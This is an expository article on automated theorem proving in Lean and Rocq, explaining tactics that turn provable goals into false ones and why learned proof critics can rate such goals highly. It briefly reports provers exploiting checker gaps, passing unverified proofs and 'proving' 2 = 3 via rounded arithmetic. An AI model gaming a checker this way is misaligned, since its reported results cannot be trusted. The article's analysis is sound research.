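# False goal states that learned proof critics rate as promising

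## Goals, tactics and critics, and what makes a goal false

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. Mathematicians use proof assistants to verify theorems, and engineers use them to verify software. The best known are Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle. Formal proofs take people a long time to write, so researchers have built automated provers, in which a language model proposes the next step and the proof assistant executes it and returns what is left to prove. Many of these provers also contain a critic, a second model (or a second output of the same model) that scores how promising the remaining work looks.

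A prover guided by a learned critic can take a step that the proof assistant accepts but that leaves a false statement to prove, so the proof cannot be finished from there. If the critic scores that statement highly, the prover will spend its effort trying to prove it.

### Goal states and tactics

A goal state is what remains to prove at one point in a proof. It contains one or more goals, each with hypotheses the prover may use and a target it must prove. A tactic is a command that replaces a goal with new goals, or with none if it proves the goal. The short proof below adapts an example from *Tactics*, a chapter of Lean's official tutorial. Its hypotheses are that p holds (h₁) and that q holds (h₂), and its target is "p and q and p". The sign ⊢ marks a target, and the comments on the right show the targets that remain after each tactic.

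```
example (p q : Prop) (h₁ : p) (h₂ : q) : p ∧ q ∧ p := by
  apply And.intro    -- two goals:  ⊢ p   and   ⊢ q ∧ p
  exact h₁           -- one goal:   ⊢ q ∧ p
  apply And.intro    -- two goals:  ⊢ q   and   ⊢ p
  exact h₂           -- one goal:   ⊢ p
  exact h₁           -- no goals: the proof is complete
```

The tactic `apply And.intro` splits an "and" goal into its two halves, and `exact` closes a goal with a hypothesis that matches it. As the tactics run, Lean builds a single proof term, in which every open goal is a hole. When no holes remain, Lean's kernel, a small trusted checker, verifies the term.

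This style of proof goes back to LCF, a system from Edinburgh. Paulson (1985) explains in *Natural Deduction as Higher-Order Resolution* that an LCF tactic returned a list of subgoals together with a "validation", a function that turns theorems for the subgoals into a theorem for the original goal.

### A guarantee in one direction

When a tactic replaces a goal with new goals, the old goal is provable if all the new ones are. Limperg and From (2023) call this property provability-reflecting in *Aesop*, their paper on a proof search tool for Lean, and *Beyond Theorem Proving* (2025) attributes it to tactic applications in general. The converse fails for many tactics, which can turn a provable goal into new goals that are not all provable.

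In an example from Lean's tutorial, the goal 2 + 3 = 5 is provable by calculation. The tactic `generalize 3 = x` replaces the number 3 with an arbitrary natural number x, and the goal becomes 2 + x = 5, which is unprovable. Lean raises no error because the inference is correct. Anyone who had a proof of 2 + x = 5 for arbitrary x could set x to 3 and obtain the original statement. Lean does not check whether such a proof exists. A provability-losing step is a tactic that the proof assistant accepts but that turns a provable goal into an unprovable one.

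Paulson had already noticed the practical difficulty of having to choose a value too early. For example, to prove that a program runs in order n² time, one must prove that it takes at most kn² steps for some constant k. A tactic for "there exists" requires a value for k immediately, before the proof has shown what k should be. If the chosen value is too small, the remaining goal is false.

None of this threatens the soundness of the proof assistant, since a proof with a false goal is never finished. But that guarantee depends on careful checking. Kripner and Straka (2026) found in *NanoProof* that an older version of their prover's interface to Lean skipped the kernel's check on individual tactics. The prover exploited this gap and "proved" 12 validation problems with proofs that Lean itself rejects.

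Aesop relies on its users for the missing direction. They mark a rule as safe if it keeps provable goals provable, and after applying a safe rule Aesop never returns to the original goal. After an unsafe rule, it keeps the original goal available in case another rule works better. In a thread in the Lean Zulip Chat Archive (2025), Limperg gives an example of an unsafe rule, which derives x ≤ y from x < y. Applying this rule to the provable goal 3 ≤ 3 leaves the false goal 3 < 3.

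Learned provers generally have no such labels. Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026) report in *On Reasoning-Centric LLM-based Automated Theorem Proving* that existing proof agents keep every tactic the proof assistant validates, including tactics that lead into unprovable branches. Their prover for Rocq prompts a language model to review the riskier kinds of tactic after the proof assistant accepts them.

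### Four ways for a goal to resist proof

A goal is **false** if it has a counterexample, meaning values for its variables that satisfy every hypothesis but violate the target. For example, 2 + x = 5 is false because x = 4 is a counterexample. The equation holds for x = 3, but a proof must cover every x, because the goal's local variables are universally quantified even though Lean displays them without a "for all". A goal with no variables, such as 3 < 3, is false if its target does not hold.

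Whether a goal is false depends on its hypotheses as well as its target. If the user writes `generalize h : 3 = x` instead, Lean keeps the hypothesis h, which records that x equals 3. The target is again 2 + x = 5, but x = 4 is no longer a counterexample because it violates h, and the goal is provable. If a goal's hypotheses contradict each other, no values satisfy them all, so the goal is provable whatever its target.

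The same reading applies when disproving a goal. To disprove 2 + x = 5, one has to prove that "for all x, 2 + x = 5" is false. Proving 2 + x ≠ 5 for arbitrary x is impossible, since that statement fails at x = 3. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind prover that therefore moves all local hypotheses back into the statement before negating it.

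A **hard** goal is provable, but the prover at hand cannot prove it within its budget, so whether a goal is hard depends on the prover as well as the goal. In *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022) tested their prover on 160 mathematical identities, including sinh(x/2) = sinh(x)/√(2(1 + cosh(x))), which it proved in 82 steps. Before training on its own proof searches, the model never solved more than 36% of the identities. With that training, it solved 91.3% after a similar number of attempts. More than half of the identities were therefore hard for the first model but not for the second.

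Some goals are **true but not provable from the available axioms**. For example, Rocq cannot prove "p or not p" for an arbitrary statement p without additional axioms, even though the goal has no counterexample, since it holds whether p is true or false. Lean can prove it using its axiom of choice. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if Lean's axioms are consistent, Lean cannot prove the arithmetical statement that expresses their consistency. Neither a search for proofs nor a search for counterexamples will ever settle a goal of this kind.

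Lastly, a goal may be **true but stuck on the chosen route**. Sun and colleagues give an example from CompCert, a verified C compiler. The lemma concerns data items laid out consecutively in memory. To check the alignment of two joined lists starting at position `pos`, it is enough to check the first list from `pos` and the second from where the first ends. A model proposed fixing `pos` and then arguing by induction on the first list. Rocq accepted both tactics, but the planned induction could not work because its hypothesis covered only position `pos`, while the target concerned the position one item further on. The goal was still true, being an instance of the lemma, and a prover could have started a second, more general induction from there. The fix was to go back and begin the induction before fixing `pos`.

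The four cases can look much alike, since in each the prover has tried and has no proof, but they call for different next steps. More search may prove a hard goal but is wasted on a false one. CoCo-Prover, a program verification system described in *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (Yao, Holzer and colleagues, 2026), has a component for this decision. After a failed attempt, a prompted language model, not a trained critic, considers whether the goal is false, or provable but being attempted along an unnecessarily expensive path. If it suspects the goal is false, it tries concrete values to look for a counterexample.

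### One false goal is enough

When a tactic produces several goals, the prover must prove all of them, so a single false goal makes the whole goal state unprovable. Limperg and From illustrate this with the target "False and (P and Q)". Once Aesop has split off the goal "False" and found that no rule proves it, the search can stop without trying to prove P or Q.

A theorem may be true even if the prover reaches a false goal while trying to prove it. Provers usually search an AND/OR tree, in which they may choose any tactic at each goal but must then prove every goal that the tactic produces. A false goal therefore rules out the tactic that produced it, but the prover can still go back and try the alternatives. Lample and colleagues report that tactics often produce subgoals that can't be proved, and that the model wastes much of its search budget on them. They contrast this with chess and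 Go, where a weak move does not necessarily lose the game.

Goals that share an undecided value have to be judged together. Kripner and Straka use the goal 2 ≤ 5 as an example. To prove it via an intermediate number, Lean creates the goals 2 ≤ ?m and ?m ≤ 5, where ?m is a placeholder (a metavariable) that the prover may fill in later. The prover chooses ?m, which is not universally quantified, so it makes little sense to call either goal false in isolation. If the prover closes the first goal with ?m = 7, the second becomes 7 ≤ 5, which is false.

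### No program decides provability

No program can take any goal and report, always correctly and after finite time, whether it is provable. For any computer program P, there is a Lean goal stating that P eventually halts. If P halts, a record of its run yields a proof, and if P never halts, the goal is false and has no proof, as long as Lean proves no false statements of this kind. A program that decided provability would therefore also decide whether arbitrary programs halt, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

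A program can still enumerate all possible proofs, and it will eventually find one if one exists. It can also enumerate values for the variables, and it will eventually find a counterexample if one exists, provided it can compute whether the hypotheses and the target hold for given values. Neither search has a time limit after which finding nothing shows that no proof or counterexample exists.

Algorithms can decide whether some restricted kinds of statement are true. Truth tables settle any formula built from "and", "or" and "not". Statements about integers that use only addition, comparison and quantifiers are also decidable (Mojżesz Presburger, 1929), as are polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers (Alfred Tarski). Such methods can easily decide the goal 2 + x = 5. However, statements about integers are no longer decidable in general once they can include multiplication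 of unknowns. Goals in real proofs also tend to mention newly defined functions and data types, so many of them are not among these restricted kinds.

### What a critic predicts

Provers have no general test for whether a goal is false, so they use estimates. A critic takes a goal state as text and returns a number, which usually has one of two meanings.

In the first form, the score is a chance of proof. The critic of Lample and colleagues is limited to two answers, provable and unprovable, and its score is the probability it assigns to provable. For a tactic that leaves several goals, they multiply the scores, which assumes, for simplicity, that the goals are independent. Three goals at 0.9 each give about 0.73, but if one of them is false, the correct figure is 0. They define the score as an estimate of their own prover's ability to find a proof, so a low score is right for a hard goal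 as well as for a false one.

The second form is a distance to the end of the proof. AlphaProof's critic estimates the negative of the number of tactics still needed. When several goals are open, it counts only the longest branch, so goals that need 3 and 8 more steps have a combined value of −8. NanoProof follows AlphaProof in this. In *LeanProgress*, George, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict the number of remaining steps. Its predictions were off by 3.15 steps on average when its input also included the tactics used so far.

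A false goal has no proof, so its distance to the end of a proof is undefined or infinite, and a critic that predicts this distance may be unable to represent that. NanoProof's critic chooses among the values 1 to 64. AlphaProof's search converts a distance of n steps into a score of γ^(n−1), where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, so an infinite distance would score 0. If NanoProof applies the same formula with its own discount of 0.98, its critic's worst possible prediction, 64, still scores about 0.28.

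The most common use of a critic is to order a search, so that the prover works on promising goals first. When Lample and colleagues replaced their critic's estimates with a constant 0.5, the share of identities solved fell from 78.1% to 65.6%. George and colleagues combined predicted distances with the tactic model's own probabilities and reported an improvement of 3.8% over a baseline that proved 41.4% of theorems. In this role, a wrong score wastes search time. The prover expands a false goal and its descendants until their scores fall or the search budget runs out, and sometimes fails to prove the theorem as a result. The mistake doesn't change the tactic model unless someone later trains it on the search.

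The other use is to provide a shaping reward, which is given for intermediate steps in addition to the reward for a finished proof. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded actions more likely. If the critic scores 2 + x = 5 above 2 + 3 = 5 and the prover receives the difference as reward, training pushes the prover to generalize the same way again, on other theorems too. A tendency learned from a wrong score persists when the critic is no longer used. Its strength will depend on the size of the shaping reward relative to the reward for finishing.

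Published shaping rewards often come from simpler sources than a trained critic, and George and colleagues mention rewards only as a hope for the future. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) uses a formula that compares the number of open goals before and after each tactic. By that measure, the step from 2 + 3 = 5 to 2 + x = 5 only fails to make progress, because there is one goal before and one after. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) derives its scores for individual tactics from Lean's feedback, and justifies them with an idealised value that rises along a proof until the first error, when it drops to zero. But a provability-losing step causes no error, so under that assumption the value keeps rising after the proof has become impossible, and whichever later tactic Lean rejects is blamed.

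## Steps that turn a provable goal into a false one

*Beyond Theorem Proving* describes working backward as replacing the target with a condition that would be sufficient to prove it. If the condition is also necessary, the new goal is true whenever the old one is. A stronger condition may fail for some values that satisfy the hypotheses and the old target, which makes the new goal false. Discarding a hypothesis can also make the goal false, even though the target stays the same.

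### Forgetting a fact

One of any two consecutive numbers is even, so n(n + 1) is even for every natural number n. The tactic `generalize` can turn this into a false goal:

```
n : ℕ      ⊢ Even (n * (n + 1))
-- generalize n * (n + 1) = m
n m : ℕ    ⊢ Even m                  -- false at m = 1
```

The target was true only because m stood for a product of consecutive numbers, and the tactic discards that fact. The new target still looks simpler, since it has one variable in place of a product, and generalizing is a normal move in mathematics because a more general statement is sometimes easier to prove. As with 2 + x = 5, naming the equation (`generalize h : n * (n + 1) = m`) prevents the loss. Lean's reference manual lists a similar tactic, `clear_value`, which turns a variable with a definition into an arbitrary one and also has a variant that keeps the equation.

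Dropping a hypothesis works the same way:

```
n : ℕ, h : 2 ≤ n    ⊢ n + 2 ≤ 2 * n
-- clear h
n : ℕ               ⊢ n + 2 ≤ 2 * n      -- false at n = 1
```

Some tactics remove hypotheses as a side effect, so a prover can lose one it needs without deliberately clearing it. `specialize` replaces a general hypothesis with one instance of it and tries to delete the original. Suppose the hypothesis is that f(n) = 0 for every n, and the target is f(3) = 0. Specializing to n = 2 leaves only f(2) = 0, and the target then fails for a function that is 0 at 2 and 1 everywhere else. In the documentation for Aesop, Limperg describes "destruct" rules, which derive a consequence from a hypothesis and then delete the hypothesis. One such rule reduces "(α and β) and γ" to α, so a target that depended on β or γ can no longer be proved. Both kinds of step shorten the goal and leave its target unchanged.

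### Choosing a side too early

An integer whose square is 4 is either 2 or −2. Lean's tactic `left` commits the prover to the first half of an "or":

```
x : ℤ, h : x ^ 2 = 4    ⊢ x = 2 ∨ x = -2
-- left
x : ℤ, h : x ^ 2 = 4    ⊢ x = 2              -- false at x = -2
```

Choosing the left side of "x = 2 or x = −2" leaves a short equation that is true for only one of the two solutions of x² = 4. Lecture slides by Limperg contain a milder case, with A and C as hypotheses and "B or C" as the goal. Choosing the left side leaves B, which does not follow from A and C. The search can then go back and choose C, which is a hypothesis. For x² = 4, going back does not help, because the right side is false when x = 2. The prover needs more information about x before it chooses a side.

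The prover can use an exhaustive case split to determine whether `left` or `right` is correct. From x² = 4 it derives (x − 2)(x + 2) = 0, so one of the factors is 0, and it makes each possibility a separate goal. In the first, x is 2 and `left` is correct. In the second, x is −2 and `right` is correct. A split like this never loses provability, because each new goal has the old target and one more hypothesis, so a counterexample to either new goal would also be a counterexample to the old one. But the split doubles the number of goals, which can look like a step backward.

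A prover can also assume that one side of an "or" is false and use that assumption to prove the other side. *Understanding and maintaining tactics graphically* (2016) shows the proof assistant ProofPower doing this with the target "x ≥ 3 or x ≤ 4". Neither side is provable alone, since the left fails at x = 0 and the right fails at x = 5. ProofPower's simplification tactic turns the target into "if x is not at least 3, then x ≤ 4", which is equivalent to the original.

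A case split does lose provability if it forgets the equation it split on. Cogumbreiro, in *CS720*, a set of lecture slides on Rocq, uses a function that returns true for 3 and 5 and false for every other number. The theorem is that n is odd whenever the function returns true. Splitting on whether n equals 3 should give a first case in which n is 3, but Rocq's plain `destruct` does not record that:

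```
n : nat, eq1 : (if n =? 3 then true else
                if n =? 5 then true else false) = true    ⊢ oddb n = true
-- destruct (n =? 3), first case
n : nat, eq1 : true = true                                ⊢ oddb n = true   -- false at n = 0
```

The complicated hypothesis was the only one that contained any information about n, and it has now become "true = true". The information is lost, although the change looks like a successful simplification. Adding `eqn:H` to the command keeps the result of the comparison, so the goal stays provable.

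### Lemmas that require too much

The inequality 2xy ≤ x² + y² holds for all real x and y because the right side minus the left side is (x − y)². A prover that doesn't find this proof may try a middle term s. According to the Lean community's manual page *Basic tactics / assumptions*, `trans s` splits such a goal into two, here 2xy ≤ s and s ≤ x² + y².

```
x y : ℝ    ⊢ 2 * x * y ≤ x ^ 2 + y ^ 2
-- trans x ^ 2
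x y : ℝ    ⊢ 2 * x * y ≤ x ^ 2           -- false at x = y = 1
x y : ℝ    ⊢ x ^ 2 ≤ x ^ 2 + y ^ 2       -- true
```

The second goal needs only the fact that squares are not negative, so a prover can close it at once. The one inequality left is shorter than the original, but it is false, since at x = y = 1 it becomes 2 ≤ 1.

Applying a hypothesis can also turn a provable goal into a false one. *How to prove it in Natural Deduction* (Miranda-Perea, Linares-Arévalo and Aliseda, 2015) works through a proof of s from p, given the hypotheses "p implies q or r", "q implies r" and "r implies s". Applying "r implies s" leaves the goal r, and "q implies r" then seems the natural choice, since its conclusion is exactly r. But applying it leaves q, which doesn't follow from the hypotheses, because they all hold when p, r and s are true and q is false. Proving "q or r" first and splitting on it avoids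 the problem, since r follows if q holds, and otherwise r holds already.

A lemma that is useful in general may be wrong for a particular goal. One lemma in the Aesop documentation states that joining two lists gives a non-empty list if the first list is non-empty. Applying it leaves the goal of proving that the first list is non-empty, which is false if the hypotheses guarantee only that the second is. Limperg therefore marks the lemma as unsafe, so that Aesop can also try the second list.

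Rewriting a provable goal with an equation normally leaves it provable, but some equations hold only under a condition, which becomes a new goal. For example, x/x = 1 requires x ≠ 0. Lean defines division by zero to be zero, so x/x ≤ 1 holds for every real x. Rewriting x/x to 1 leaves two goals, the trivial 1 ≤ 1 and x ≠ 0, which is false at x = 0.

Some tactics choose the lemma themselves. To prove f(a) = f(b), `congr` leaves the goal a = b, because equal inputs give equal outputs. But f(a) = f(b) can be true when a = b is false. The Lean manual includes the example f(g(x + y)) = f(g(y + x)), which follows from x + y = y + x. Without a depth limit, `congr` also splits the addition and leaves x = y and y = x, which are both false at x = 0, y = 1.

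The related tactic `convert` uses a fact that almost matches the target and leaves the differences to prove. If the hypothesis is that 2n + 1 is prime and the target is that n + n + 1 is prime, the useful difference is n + n = 2n. But both sides of that equation apply an operation to two arguments, so if nothing stops it, `convert` matches them piece by piece. This leaves one goal that addition equals multiplication and another that n = 2, and the second may look the most harmless of all the examples here. The Lean community calls them "two impossible goals" and recommends limiting the depth of the matching.

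### Wrong witnesses and false claims

To prove that something exists, a prover usually has to name it, as with the constant k in Paulson's running-time example. A wrong value, or witness, can pass part of the test:

```
⊢ ∃ x : ℤ, x ^ 2 = 4 ∧ x < 0
-- use 2
⊢ 2 ^ 2 = 4 ∧ 2 < 0                      -- false: 2 is not negative
```

Choosing the wrong witness can make a provable existential goal false. When the goal has variables, a witness may work for some of their values and not for others. For the target "some m is greater than n", the witness 5 removes the quantifier but leaves 5 > n, which is false at n = 5, whereas n + 1 always works. A prover cannot try every candidate, because a witness can be an arbitrarily long expression, as *Nazrin* (2026), a paper on a neural proof tactic for Lean, points out.

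False intermediate claims are similar. In Lean, `have` introduces a claim, which leaves one goal to prove the claim and another to prove the original target with its help. Suppose the prover claims that n is even on the way to proving that n(n + 1) is even:

```
n : ℕ                 ⊢ Even (n * (n + 1))
-- have h : Even n
n : ℕ                 ⊢ Even n                  -- false at n = 1
n : ℕ, h : Even n     ⊢ Even (n * (n + 1))      -- true
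```

The claim makes the second goal easier than the original, because an even number times anything is even. A stronger claim makes the second goal easier still. A prover could even claim `False`, which would close the second goal immediately but leave the first one unprovable unless the hypotheses contradict each other. `suffices` works the same way, except that the step includes the proof of the second goal, so only the claim is left to prove. If the prover also supplies a proof of the claim, the goal stays provable, because the hypotheses already implied the claim.

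In 2015, Miranda-Perea and colleagues thought that inventing lemmas was difficult, if not impossible, for automatic provers. Language models now do it routinely, and some plan a whole proof as a set of lemmas, any of which may be false.

### Exfalso and proof by contradiction

A contradiction implies everything, so a prover may replace any target with False and try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses. Lean's tactic for this is `exfalso`. People use it for the impossible branches of a case split, for instance when one hypothesis is 0 < n and the branch has added n = 0. If the hypotheses don't contradict each other, `exfalso` always produces a false goal, because any values that satisfy the hypotheses are a counterexample.

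Proof by contradiction, Lean's `by_contra`, also changes the target to False, but it first adds the negation of the old target as a hypothesis:

```
n : ℕ, h : 0 < n                        ⊢ n ≤ n ^ 2
-- exfalso
n : ℕ, h : 0 < n                        ⊢ False       -- false at n = 1
-- by_contra h'  (in place of exfalso)
n : ℕ, h : 0 < n, h' : ¬ n ≤ n ^ 2      ⊢ False       -- provable
```

In the last goal, n = 1 is not a counterexample because it violates h'. No natural number satisfies h', so the hypotheses are contradictory and the goal is provable. More generally, any counterexample to the goal after `by_contra` satisfies the old hypotheses and violates the old target, so it was already a counterexample before the step. In classical logic, the goals before and after the step are equivalent.

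A critic that looked only at the target would have to give both goals the same score, since both targets are `False`. The goals differ only in one hypothesis, which may be one of dozens. `False` is also about as short as a target can be, so judged by target length alone, `exfalso` always looks like progress.

A proof can switch its target to False without naming `exfalso`. According to the Lean manual, `apply_assumption` does this when no hypothesis fits the target, and then tries again. If it then finds the hypothesis "P implies not Q", it leaves two goals, P and Q. P and Q cannot both hold under that hypothesis, so at least one of them is false unless the hypotheses are contradictory. Neither goal contains False, and they may not resemble the original target. `solve_by_elim` has the same fallback but is less risky, because it either proves the goal completely or fails. Users can turn the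 fallback off in its options.

Miranda-Perea and colleagues mention a direct version for classical logic, in which the prover picks a hypothesis "not A" and tries to prove A. If the hypothesis is n ≠ 0 and the target is n ≤ n², the new goal is n = 0, which looks like an ordinary equation about n but contradicts the hypothesis.

### Safe and unsafe rules

Isabelle has long distinguished safe rules from unsafe ones, which can turn a provable goal into an unprovable one. Paulson (1996), in *Generic Automatic Proof Tools*, calls a rule safe if its premises are logically equivalent to its conclusion and each premise is in some sense smaller, so that repeated use terminates. Isabelle's automatic tactics may apply safe rules at any time but try unsafe rules only as a last resort.

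One of the unsafe rules works much like `specialize`: it uses a "for all" hypothesis once and then discards it. Paulson accepted this because it allowed a simple depth-first search that did not loop. As a result, the search could not prove some true statements, such as "there is an x such that, for every y, if x has property ψ then so does y". Such statements rarely came up in practice, and the tactic found a 153-step proof of a standard test problem in about four seconds. An unsafe step is not necessarily a bad one, since a prover that never took one could hardly prove that anything exists.

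Isabelle also has a tactic, `safe_tac`, that applies only safe rules. In a proof about combinators, a simple model of computation, Paulson used it to turn the four cases of an induction into thirteen goals without making any provable case unprovable. A reward based on the number of open goals, like Leanabell-Prover-V2's, would score this increase as a step backward, while `exfalso` keeps the number at one.

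Aesop uses the same distinction between safe and unsafe rules in Lean. By default, splitting an "and" in the target is safe, and so is splitting an "or" in the hypotheses. Choosing a side of an "or" in the target is unsafe, with an assumed success probability of 50%. Applying a "for all" hypothesis whose conclusion matches the target is also unsafe, with an assumed probability of 75%, unless the hypothesis has no premises and closes the goal. Each percentage is assigned to a rule and does not depend on whether the resulting goal is false. Users can set the percentages for their own rules.

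"Safe" has a slightly different meaning in Aesop, however, because Limperg and From define it relative to the whole set of rules. Suppose the user adds a rule that proves "P and Q" in one step, but no rules that prove P or Q separately. Splitting the "and" is then unsafe, because Aesop will never apply the added rule. The split still can't turn a true goal into a false one, since P and Q both hold whenever "P and Q" does. A step that is unsafe in Aesop's sense can therefore leave goals that are true but hard for that prover to prove, so logical equivalence is the more useful test for finding false goals.

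### Closing one goal can falsify another

A safe rule can become unsafe when a goal contains an unknown. Paulson's example is the rule that something belongs to the intersection of A and B if it belongs to both. Using it on "w is in R ∩ S", where R and S are known sets, is safe. But if the goal is "w is in ?R", where ?R is a placeholder that the prover has yet to fill in, the rule applies only if the prover sets ?R to an intersection of two further unknowns. Paulson calls this unsafe because it might falsify other goals that mention ?R, and because the prover could repeat it forever. Any set R can be written as R ∩ R, so the first guess still leaves every set possible, and other goals can become false only when later steps fill in the two new unknowns.

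The earlier goals 2 ≤ ?m and ?m ≤ 5 are a simpler case. Closing the first with ?m = 7 makes the second false. Such a step looks excellent by almost any measure of progress because it removes a goal and creates no new ones. The harm is visible only in a goal that the tactic was not applied to.

A related mistake is to introduce a placeholder before a case split. Suppose the hypothesis is "P(0) or P(1)" and the target is "P(m) for some m". If the prover introduces a placeholder ?m before splitting, the same ?m has to work in both cases. Setting it to 0 leaves a second goal of deriving P(0) from P(1), which is false for a property that holds only at 1. If the prover splits first, it can choose 0 in one case and 1 in the other. Limperg and From give a similar reason for making witness introduction an unsafe rule. A placeholder can refer only to hypotheses that existed when Aesop created it, so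 creating it too early can exclude the witness that a later step would have provided.

In *Nazrin*'s proof steps, a filled placeholder keeps its value unless the prover backtracks. Aesop explores several branches side by side, so it copies goals instead of backtracking in this way. When a rule fills a placeholder while working on one goal, Aesop copies every other goal that contains the placeholder, inserts the value, and places the copies below that rule. For the goals 2 ≤ ?m and ?m ≤ 5, the branch with ?m = 7 then contains 7 ≤ 5, and a branch with ?m = 3 contains 3 ≤ 5. A critic in such a search has to score these copies, because the original ?m ≤ 5 doesn't show which value the prover chose.

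### Induction with a hypothesis that is too weak

Induction can also leave a prover stuck, but usually without making the goal false. *Tactics: More Basic Tactics*, a textbook chapter on Rocq, tries to prove that if double n equals double m, then n equals m. The failed proof fixes n and then uses induction on m. In the main case, n is n' + 1 and m is m' + 1, and the prover arrives at this goal:

```
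eq  : double (n' + 1) = double (m' + 1)
IH  : double (n' + 1) = double m'  →  n' + 1 = m'
⊢ n' = m'
```

The induction hypothesis IH is about n' + 1, but the prover needs it for n'. The prover can't adjust the hypothesis because it fixed n before starting the induction. The goal is still true, because eq implies it. As with the CompCert lemma, the remedy is to make the induction more general by putting n back under a "for all".

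If a statement holds for all natural numbers, then the base case and the step of an induction proof are also true. Both are special cases of the statement, and the step only adds the induction hypothesis as an assumption. Even an unlimited search would therefore find no counterexample to either.

Induction can turn a provable goal into a false one when it also discards information. For example, False can be proved from the hypothesis "1 is even" because 1 is not even. But Rocq's `induction` tactic, applied to this hypothesis, first replaces 1 with an arbitrary number. The base case then has the target False and no hypotheses, so it is false. Using Rocq's `remember` tactic first avoids the problem by storing the value in an equation.

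A prover can also get stuck on a goal that is still true. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, a model attempted a problem from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad about an unknown function on the integers. After some accepted simplifications, it called `omega`, a procedure for linear integer arithmetic, which failed because it cannot handle the quantifiers and unknown function still in the goal. Simplifications of this kind preserve truth, so a check for counterexamples would not have detected that the prover had failed to make progress.

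### Which tactics can lose provability

The table sorts common Lean tactics by whether they can make a provable goal false. It assumes classical logic and, except in the row on closing a goal, that the tactic does not fill in an unknown shared with another goal.

| Class | Tactic | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | `intro` | Moves a variable or premise into the hypotheses |
| Always safe | `constructor` on "and" or "if and only if" | The parts together are equivalent to the whole |
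| Always safe | `cases` on an "or" hypothesis, `by_cases` | The cases cover every possibility |
| Always safe | `by_contra` | Keeps the negated target as a hypothesis |
| Always safe | `have` with a proof supplied | The hypotheses already implied the claim |
| Safe under a condition | `generalize`, `clear_value`, a case split on an expression | The tactic keeps the equation, or the proof does not need it |
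| Safe under a condition | `clear`, `specialize`, `replace` | The proof does not need the deleted hypothesis |
| Safe under a condition | `rw` | Any side conditions of the equation hold |
| Safe under a condition | `exfalso` | The hypotheses contradict each other |
| Safe under a condition | `exact`, `assumption`, `rfl` when they close a goal | Any shared unknown receives a value that suits the other goals |
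| Safe under a condition | `induction` | No needed fact about the variable is forgotten; the goal may still get stuck |
| Unsafe | `left`, `right` | The chosen side may fail where the other holds |
| Unsafe | `use`, `exists` | The witness may be wrong |
| Unsafe | `apply` with a one-way lemma, `trans` | The premises or the middle term may require too much |
| Unsafe | `congr`, `convert` | Equal outputs do not imply equal inputs |
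| Unsafe | `suffices`, `have` without a proof | The claim may be false |

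## Why a critic can give a false goal a high score

A trained critic can steer a prover into a goal that has no proof. *MPS-Prover* (2025) documents one such search in Lean. The prover's critic predicts how far each goal state is from a finished proof, and the search expands the state with the smallest predicted distance. The critic improves most decisions, but in the documented search it led the prover to a state that had become unprovable, where the prover wasted its later steps.

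The most likely source of such errors is the critic's training labels. A critic learns from goal states paired with target scores. The score usually records how long the goal's proof was or whether a search found one, and rarely whether the goal is true.

### Learning from proved goals only

NanoProof's critic predicts the depth of the remaining proof. Kripner and Straka first train it on 258,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. The prover then attempts about 97,000 statements that software has translated into Lean. It stores every proof it finds and trains on the stored steps, mixed with some of the human steps.

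Unless the proof checker accepts an invalid proof, this critic never trains on a false goal. Every goal in a finished proof is provable, because the rest of the proof proves it. Some of the translated statements are probably false, and the searches surely reach many false goals, but the stored data excludes failed attempts and the abandoned branches of successful ones. Kripner and Straka also cut redundant tactics from a proof before storing it, which in one run shortened 59% of the proofs longer than one tactic.

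The label therefore gives the depth of a goal's proof if it has one. Suppose that 30% of goals with a certain shape are provable, and that the provable ones need three more tactics. A critic trained only on proved goals will learn to predict 3. The search turns this into a score of 0.98, using the discount of 0.99 per step that Hubert and colleagues use in AlphaProof. If the unprovable goals counted as 0, the average score would be 0.29.

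The training data don't determine what the critic predicts for a false goal such as 2 + x = 5. The prediction may be small, because the goal resembles many short equations that Lean proves in one step, or large, if the goal looks unlike anything in a finished proof. This is an inference from how Kripner and Straka collect their data, and they do not report testing it. But it explains how a critic could predict well on every goal it trained on and still rate a false goal as nearly finished.

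In *REAP*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of label for Reaper-1, a Lean prover with 1.7 billion parameters. They train its critic only on proofs that pass Lean's final check, and sort the remaining cost of each state into 32 bins. Late in training, they keep at most two proofs per theorem, the ones with the lowest cost. AlphaProof also discards failed attempts.

A bug can still put a false goal into such data, as when NanoProof's older Lean interface accepted faulty proofs. Lample and colleagues had a worse case in Equations, their environment for mathematical identities. An early version checked numerical subgoals with rounded arithmetic, and their model learned to "prove" any statement. It proved 2 = 3 by applying exponentials and a minus sign to both sides until both rounded to 0. A critic trained on those results would have learned to score 2 = 3 as provable.

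### Why training on disproofs need not help

AlphaProof also trains on disproofs, which might seem to supply the missing false goals. However, a disproof is itself a proof, namely of the negated statement, so all its goals are provable. To disprove "for all x, 2 + x = 5", the prover goes through these goals:

```
⊢ ∃ x : ℕ, 2 + x ≠ 5       -- the negated statement: two tactics left
-- refine ⟨0, ?_⟩
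⊢ 2 + 0 ≠ 5                 -- one tactic left
-- norm_num
-- no goals: the disproof is complete
```

The critic learns from this disproof that "some x satisfies 2 + x ≠ 5" is two tactics from the end. Hubert and colleagues describe the negation as an operation the environment performs, so the stored steps presumably begin after it and do not include the goal 2 + x = 5.

A critic scores one goal state at a time, and the training objective doesn't link a statement's score to that of its negation. The critic can therefore rate both as two tactics away from a finished proof without incurring any training loss. When the negation is easy to prove, the trainer could use that proof to label the original goal as false, but this would require an additional training example and a critic that can represent "no proof" as an answer.

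### Counting unproved goals as negatives

Other critics do train on goals without proofs. *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (2020), which introduced the prover GPT-f, labels each goal from a search as P if the search proved it and N if it didn't. The critic's score is the probability the model assigns to P. *Reinforcement Learning of Theorem Proving* (2018) instead labels states by the outcome of the whole search. If the search succeeds, its recorded states get 1, reduced slightly for each inference still needed. If the search fails, they all get 0, including any state one inference away from a proof when the search stopped.

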